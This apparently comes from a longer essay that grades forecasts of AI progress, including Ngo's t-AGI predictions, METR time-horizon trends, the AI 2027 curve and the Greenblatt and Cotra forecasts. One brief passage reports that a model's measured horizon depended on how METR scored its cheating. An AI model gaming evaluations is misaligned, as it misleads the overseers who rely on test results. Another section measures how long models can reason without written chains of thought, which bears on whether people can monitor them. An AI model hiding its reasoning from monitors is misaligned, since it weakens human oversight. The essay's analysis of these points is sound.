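This is a decent result but a weak test. If none of the partial successes count, the score is three. Someone with a 50% chance of being right on each of eight independent predictions would get three or fewer right about 36% of the time. If all of them count, the score is seven. The same person would get seven or more right less than 4% of the time, so that score would suggest that Ngo was too cautious. The predictions also aren't independent. Faster progress in AI would have helped nearly all of them at once, which makes very high and very low scores more likely.

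A reader asked whether Ngo meant a probability of more than 50% for each prediction or for all of them together. The second reading would be much bolder, because ten independent predictions have an even chance of all coming true only if each has a probability of about 93%. On that reading he was wrong, because the ten-minute prediction failed.

The four correct predictions about humans deserve less credit, since "the best humans" is a very high standard for AI to meet in under three years. Ngo's record still compares well with others. Taylor assessed 12 forecasts about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of the ten were too optimistic about AI. She warns of a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish short-term predictions.

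### Did length matter?

About half of the 14 predictions depend on task length: those about apps, books, films, replication, novels, plans over several days and breakthroughs. On these, the results broadly follow Ngo's order. AI built apps that a person could build in hours, partly managed books and films, and had not matched the best people at novels or plans lasting days.

Other tests from those years gave similar results. One comment under Ngo's post cites results that the UK's AI Safety Institute published in May 2024. Two leading models completed 20–40% of tasks that take a person less than an hour, such as fixing a problem on a computer, but none of the tasks that could take four hours or more. On the longer tasks they made good initial plans, but then didn't test their solutions enough or failed to correct early mistakes.

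The ten-minute prediction fits less neatly, because AI could build simple apps before it could do every ten-minute chore, even though Ngo had put developing an app at the 1-day level of his scale. This doesn't contradict the definition of a t-AGI, which only requires a system to win on most tasks. But it shows that the variety of tasks a system must handle can matter more than their length.

Ngo's own rule of thumb about 100t-AGIs should also have made him careful. It implies that a system at the 1,000-minute level, or almost 17 hours, should be far ahead of every human at ten-minute tasks, but he put even the 1-hour level a couple of years away. A system could beat everyone at ten-minute tasks before reaching the 1,000-minute level, but the rule gives no reason to expect that by 2025.

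### Two guesses about the speed of growth

The comments under the post contain two more predictions, about how fast t would grow. Kokotajlo asked how long it would take for AI to act coherently over several days. Ngo's "very haphazard" answer was that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years, which is a doubling every 5.4 months. He started from one second and counted 10,000 seconds in a day, so reaching a day would take four tenfold increases, or six years. He therefore expected coherence over several days in six to seven years, around 2029 or 2030. Using the 28,800 seconds in a working day would add only eight months.

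The starting point matters more. Ngo wrote that existing systems were already close to the 1-minute level. Starting from one minute, systems would reach the 1-hour level under his rule in 2.7 years, around the start of 2026, which roughly fits his claim that this level was a couple of years away. Starting from one second, they would take 5.3 years and reach it in late 2028.

Kokotajlo expected growth to accelerate. He thought AIs that were very good at all tasks of about half an hour would quickly generalise to much longer ones with a little more scaling and tuning. He also expected these AIs to do much of the work of AI research, so the next step would come sooner. He put both forecasts in a table, with t in seconds. This version adds METR's 50% horizons for comparison.

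| Year | Ngo's rule, as Kokotajlo understood it | Kokotajlo's guess | METR's software horizon early in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | – |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | Infinite | – |

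Ngo's column continues to a million seconds in 2032, or about 280 hours of work.

The lengths in the columns aren't comparable, because Ngo and Kokotajlo meant nearly all or most intellectual tasks and METR mainly measures software tasks, but the growth rates are. METR's horizon went from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to about 12 hours in February 2026, a 206-fold increase. That is a tenfold increase every 1.25 years, slightly faster than Ngo's rule, which gives about five hours for February 2026 if we start from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

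Ngo's guess was very close, given that he thought someone could persuade him to double or halve it. The evidence doesn't clearly show that the pace he predicted was too slow. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at 5.3 hours the measured pace almost exactly matches his.

The two forecasts differ mainly in the last year of data:

| | 2023 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
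| Ngo's rule | 22-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Kokotajlo's guess | 20-fold | 20-fold |
| METR's software horizon | 17-fold | 12-fold |

Until early 2025, Kokotajlo's and Ngo's predictions were almost indistinguishable. In 2023 Kokotajlo had regretted that their views would not diverge strongly until it was nearly too late. Over the following year, the time horizon METR measured grew 12-fold, which is proportionally closer to Kokotajlo's 20-fold than to Ngo's 4.6-fold. But the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 allows for growth of anywhere from about 5-fold to 66-fold, so one year of data isn't enough to tell whether growth is steady or accelerating.

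Kokotajlo planned to watch the speed of AI research itself for signs that growth was about to "go critical". METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives him some support.

However, the task lengths he predicted look too long. He said his numbers describe an AGI that can do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of a given length, so in 2026 AI should have handled nearly every task of about 33 minutes. The rough curve fitted to OpenAI's research tasks in October 2026 gives a success rate of about 70% at that length, and those tasks are in a field where AI is strong.

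Kokotajlo also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do everything Ngo left to the best humans, except possibly manual labour, which might take another year or two. With a year left, AI is closest to carrying out the several-day plans, at least in software. It would have to improve much more to write better novels than the best authors. Kokotajlo's forecasts have since changed. Taylor quotes him in 2025 as expecting strong AGI within five to ten years, but by November 2026 he and his co-forecasters had returned to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

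### Why software horizons can't settle it

Ngo's rule fits METR's chart well, but the rule is about most cognitive tasks. If AI became able to do longer software tasks while its ability at legal work or event planning barely changed, METR's chart would look the same.

Ngo put the systems of 2023 between one second and one minute, and METR later estimated GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes. The two use different standards, so this doesn't show that Ngo underestimated GPT-4. A constant gap between the standards wouldn't matter for a growth rule, but the gap may not be constant, since the recent speed-up is clearest in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the results.

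The success rates from OpenAI imply a horizon that doubled about every five months in 2026, close to Ngo's 5.4 months. The tasks are real, but they still come from AI research, and the estimate depends on four numbers. In his 2025 talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR researcher Joel Becker points to work that capability measurements miss, including physical production and work with messy data.

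The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), who collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that AI abilities mostly rise gradually across many tasks rather than jump suddenly in narrow sets of them. This supports Ngo's expectation that AI would improve across many kinds of work, not only software. The study can't confirm his growth rate, though, and it covers only text tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out much of the screen-based work on which horizons were far shorter.

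A direct test of the growth rules would need a fair sample of cognitive tasks and experts working on them for fixed times. One reader of Ngo's post suggested a published procedure for sampling task descriptions from a language model, so that nobody could pick tasks to suit a conclusion. Another read "most cognitive tasks" and "most human experts" as setting a 50% threshold for each. Using both suggestions, researchers could give experts a minute, an hour and a day on the sampled tasks, then record the longest time at which an AI still beats more than half of the experts on more than half of the tasks. Repeating this every year with new models would show how fast t grows.

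## How have forecasts of measured time horizons turned out?

Forecasts of METR's time horizons are easier to grade than Ngo's predictions, because each one names a length, a success rate and a date. But only about a dozen can be checked yet, at least partly, and most of them extend the same chart, so they tend to be wrong together. Forecasts were mostly too high for 2025 and have mostly been too low for 2026.

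### METR's seven-month trend

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes, so the trend predicted about 200 minutes a year later. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, over three and a half times the predicted length. The seven-month trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

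Noise probably doesn't explain the miss. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, well above 200 minutes. The trend holds only if METR also greatly underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. The gap has since grown. The trend predicted about six hours by September 2026, while Faisal relays a figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, though that figure comes from the newer TH2 suite.

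A faster trend in METR's own data would have given a better forecast. Infobae reported in March 2025 that growth had sped up during 2024, and Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 104 days for models from that year. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that pace gives a horizon of about ten hours for February 2026. METR had reason to prefer the slower trend from the longer series, since one year contains few models. The slower trend also looked right for most of 2025. It gave about 140 minutes for November, when METR measured 162 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the same month, had a horizon of 289 minutes, twice what the slower trend gave.

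Around that time, one forum commenter extrapolated from o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and forecast an eight-hour horizon in September 2026, seven months later than it arrived. The same discussion included an earlier trend, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, in which horizons doubled every four months, so the forecast depended on which pair of models the forecaster picked.

METR also predicted in March 2025 that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. Its extrapolation put a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. That period hasn't ended, but the forecast looks too cautious. Even if horizons double every seven months from the one reported for GPT-6 Astra, they would reach a month in November 2027.

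### *AI 2027*'s curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a chart of 80% time horizons. One of its curves was superexponential and led to superhuman coding in 2027.

Readers could first check the superexponential curve in August 2025, when METR published its results for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that follows METR's measurements, listed GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Another user read the curve as showing four hours at the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 80% horizon, and called this strong evidence against the curve. The user couldn't see how any other AI model that year would close the gap.

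None did. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by the end of the year was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did not measure GPT-5.2, released in December, until February 2026, when it estimated a 50% horizon of about six hours. If GPT-5.2's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, as in METR's first results, it was a little over an hour.

Whether a forecast looks accurate depends heavily on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at the end of 2025. Anyone comparing that figure with the chart would have concluded that *AI 2027* was on schedule.

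In a reply in *tdko's Shortform*, an *AI 2027* author agreed that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, and added that his own median date was already later than the scenario's when it came out. He apologised for the curve, a simplified version of the group's timelines model, and accepted that readers could reasonably judge the group by it. He argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central trajectory, which led to superhuman coding in March 2027.

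That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the group got the trajectories by keeping only simulations that were superexponential and reached a superhuman coder in 2027. A model with a wide range of outcomes usually contains some path that passes near any one data point. The author also said that fixing a bug in how the model handled AI's speed-up of research made it fit past AI models much better but predict GPT-5 slightly worse. He expected an updated forecasting model from May 2025 to look a little worse on GPT-5 too.

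The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 as a whole. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule. At 65% of the pace, a milestone predicted for nine months after publication would take about 14 months, so a four-hour 80% horizon would have arrived around the end of May 2026 instead of the end of 2025. METR's measurements were getting close to four hours in May.

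Progress on the software benchmark SWE-bench was also slower than forecast between April and August 2025. According to a commenter in the thread, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would reach 85% by the end of August. The best score rose from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, about half of the predicted gain.

In November 2026, however, thezvi judged that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. His comparison, which is separate from the AI Futures Project's grading, concerns the pace of research rather than the length of tasks. The scenario may have been too optimistic about how long a task AI could finish at 80% success, and too pessimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could finish tasks that long.

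### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written about changing his mind on whether AI progress would be very fast in 2025. Before August of that year, he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, mainly because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. He thought such progress might have produced an 8-hour horizon at 50% by August, but GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours.

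The 8-hour figure came from a fast scenario that he took seriously, so it shouldn't be scored as his central forecast. But he saw somewhat less improvement than he had expected, and concluded that AGI before 2029 was now substantially less likely. He estimated that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He thought the faster rate in 2025 might reflect a single jump with o3, followed by growth nearer the historical rate.

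Six months later Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1, a doubling time of 135 days gives about 27 hours for September 2026, and 210 days gives about 13 hours. The reported value for GPT-6 Astra is around 40 hours. So Greenblatt's estimate of the 2025 pace has held up fairly well, but his suggestion that growth would return to the old rate has not. thezvi reports that he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic pointed to a larger effect.

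One commenter in *tdko's Shortform* went further than Greenblatt in 2025, expecting horizons to fall below even the slower, older trend before they reached 8 to 16 hours. When METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's, the commenter took this as a sign that growth was levelling off, but acknowledged that it was only one data point.

### Forecasts for 2026

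In an informal poll around the end of 2025, METR staff forecast the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours (12 respondents) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents). Interpolating between these figures gives a median of about 22 hours.

Cotra made a very similar forecast on 14 January 2026. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 would have put it somewhat below 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

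She withdrew her forecast seven weeks later. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of over 100 hours on the sorts of tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it.

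The METR staff underestimated progress, judging by the time horizon of about 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. Cotra's January forecast was also too low, but the result is at the edge of her range, and one outcome in five should land above an 80th percentile. Her March revision may have been too high, because horizons would reach about 85 hours by the end of December if they double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports.

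Experts outside METR were more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of about 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and the best models had nearly reached that by May of that year. Readers of *AI 2027* understood its curve to show four hours at the end of 2025. The two horizons differ by only about a quarter of a doubling, but the forecast dates are a year apart, and the actual date fell roughly in the middle.

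Even forecasts made two weeks ahead were wrong. In February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex but before METR had measured them, a forecaster asked followers on Twitter to guess their 50% horizons. The answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus, which it later corrected to 12. It measured GPT-5.3-Codex below GPT-5.2, at less than about six hours. The respondents ranked the two models in the wrong order, underestimating Opus and overestimating Codex, each by a factor of about 1.4 or more.

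The same forecaster tried to do better by predicting METR's results from other benchmarks. The method reproduced the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 well. It at first gave Opus 4.6 a horizon far above the crowd's guess, mostly because of one high score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster distrusted that score, since companies choose which results to publish, and settled on 8.7 hours. Two weeks later, Google published a long list of results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding this one model changed the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks enough to reverse the forecast, ranking Codex slightly above Opus.

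*METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth hasn't slowed yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

### Horizons without written reasoning

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read that text to monitor the models. *Think Fast*, a research paper from June 2026, measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. It used a large set of benchmarks on which the model must answer at once, and fitted curves of success against the time the tasks take humans, as METR does.

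One study used data on models from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time, had a horizon of 3 minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

In September 2026 they tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 of their benchmarks, as described in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) They told the model to begin its response with the answer, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning.

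Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. This broke the measurement. The suite had few long tasks, so the fitted curve was nearly flat and crossed 50% far beyond the tasks that the researchers had. To pin the curve down, they invented ten benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate depends heavily on this choice:

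| Treatment of the 31 short-answer benchmarks | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Used as they are | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Three invented benchmarks added (4, 8 and 16 hours) | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten invented benchmarks added (2 to 96 hours) | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Benchmarks that Astra had mastered removed | 9 minutes (single fit) | – |

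One reader asked what justified the zeros, since the fitted curve did not predict them. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to saturated benchmarks predicts very little, and that Astra still did badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku (31%) and KenKen (15%). It would be surprising if a model that fails a two-minute puzzle could do a 32-hour task in its head. They admitted that the method was not very principled.

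They judged the horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had separately estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. If this is right, Astra passed the 7-minute mark more than a year earlier than forecast, and may already have reached the level expected for 2030.

I would trust the direction of this result but treat its size as a guess. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average lead of 19.5 percentage points, and that comparison doesn't rely on invented tasks. But on the 16 benchmarks that still gave a usable horizon, the values ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of two or three minutes. That median is biased downwards because it leaves out everything Astra had mastered. The result also depends on what counts as answering at once. Adding a meaningless string of 500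 counting numbers to each question raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by about 12 points, from 77%.

The 80% horizon was much less sensitive to the invented benchmarks. Adding them raised it from 43 seconds to 1.3 minutes, while the 50% horizon changed nineteenfold. A model's 80% horizon lies among shorter tasks, where the suite still has plenty of data.

### Who erred, and in which direction?

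| Forecast | Made | Predicted horizon | For | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, seven-month trend | March 2025 | About 200 minutes at 50% | February 2026 | Too low: about 12 hours |
| METR, month-long tasks | March 2025 | 167 hours at 50% | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Open: about 40 hours reported |
| *AI 2027* curve, as readers understood it | April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% | End of 2025 | Too high: 32 minutes |
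| Commenter's line from o3 | Late 2025 | 8 hours at 50% | September 2026 | Too late: passed in February 2026 |
| METR staff poll | Around the end of 2025 | 68% chance of over 16 hours and 29% of over 32 hours, at 50% | End of 2026 | Too low: both apparently passed |
| Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% (range 15–40) | End of 2026 | Too low: about 40 hours reported |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours at 50% | End of 2026 | Not reached in published figures |
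| Twitter followers, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 7.9 hours at 50% | Two weeks later | Too low: about 12 hours |
| Twitter followers, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 8.7 hours at 50% | Two weeks later | Too high: under about 6 hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | – | About 3.4 hours at 80% | End of 2026 | Too low: nearly reached in May |
| *Think Fast* | June 2026 | 7 minutes at 50%, without written reasoning | 2028 | Too low: probably 15–40 minutes |

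Forecasters underestimated AI in seven of the nine rows with a clear direction, at both success rates. This is limited evidence of a general tendency, because six of these seven forecasts concern METR's horizons, and the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 accounts for much of the miss in several of them. *Think Fast* adds another surprise, from a different suite but the same period. There are perhaps three independent observations: 2025 was slower than the boldest scenario, early 2026 was faster than nearly everyone expected, and GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at answering without written reasoning.

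How well a forecast turned out has depended more on the year it was for than on who made it. Greenblatt became more cautious after the results of August 2025, but the next two jumps in measured horizons suggested he had been too cautious. Cotra raised her forecast after February 2026, and published horizons have so far fallen short of her new figure. Both had good reasons, but they took a few months of noisy results as a sign of the long-run pace. Even Naam, who thinks such charts badly mislead people about real work, calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

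The two forecasts of 80% horizons missed in opposite directions, so we can't tell whether people systematically misjudge them. A forecaster who works out an 80% horizon from a 50% one also has to guess the ratio between them, and METR's estimates of that ratio range from about a quarter to a tenth.

### Can anyone settle these forecasts?

The outcomes in the table are less certain than they look because METR changed its task suite while the forecasts were open. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* recalled that Greenblatt had predicted a horizon for GPT-5 of 15 minutes less than twice o3's. METR had put o3 at 92 minutes, so the forecast came to 169. On the TH1 suite, GPT-5 scored 137 minutes, or 161 with spurious failures excluded, so the forecast was too high. On TH1.1, GPT-5 scored 214 minutes, so 169 was too low. But METR had also raised o3 to 121 minutes, and twice that minus 15 is 227,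 which is close to 214. Forecasts of the ratio between two models' horizons are less affected by a change of suite than forecasts in hours.

Switching to another benchmark can change the estimates even more. In early 2026, horizons estimated from WeirdML were almost four times as long as METR's, though they doubled at a similar rate, every five months.

Changes in how METR measures time horizons can also affect how accurate a forecast looks. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent 50% horizons but slightly raised 80% horizons, so some forecasts looked more accurate afterward and others less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that results become more sensitive to the analyst's choices as models approach the limit of what the task suite can measure.

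Strong models may also have no published horizon. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. METR sensibly publishes only estimates it can stand behind. But models beyond the range of its task suite are the most likely to lack one, so the published record tends to understate horizons when a high forecast might be coming true.

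GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, with a horizon of anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored its cheating. The lowest figure left the METR staff's 32-hour threshold unmet in June 2026, while the highest meant that Cotra's revised forecast had already come true.

Cotra wondered whether the concept of a time horizon breaks down once tasks take several weeks. She argued that the pieces of an eight-hour task affect each other, but most projects of many months are more like bundles of shorter jobs that a team would do in parallel. Her colleague Tom proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. If forecasts were checked that way, a forecast of "100 hours" for one person would first have to be converted to team calendar time.

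Forecasts for the end of 2026 therefore depend on TH2. The poll of METR's staff allowed for such a change of suite, since its question about the horizon applied only if METR was still reporting something analogous to its existing measure. Someone has to decide whether a new suite with much longer tasks qualifies.
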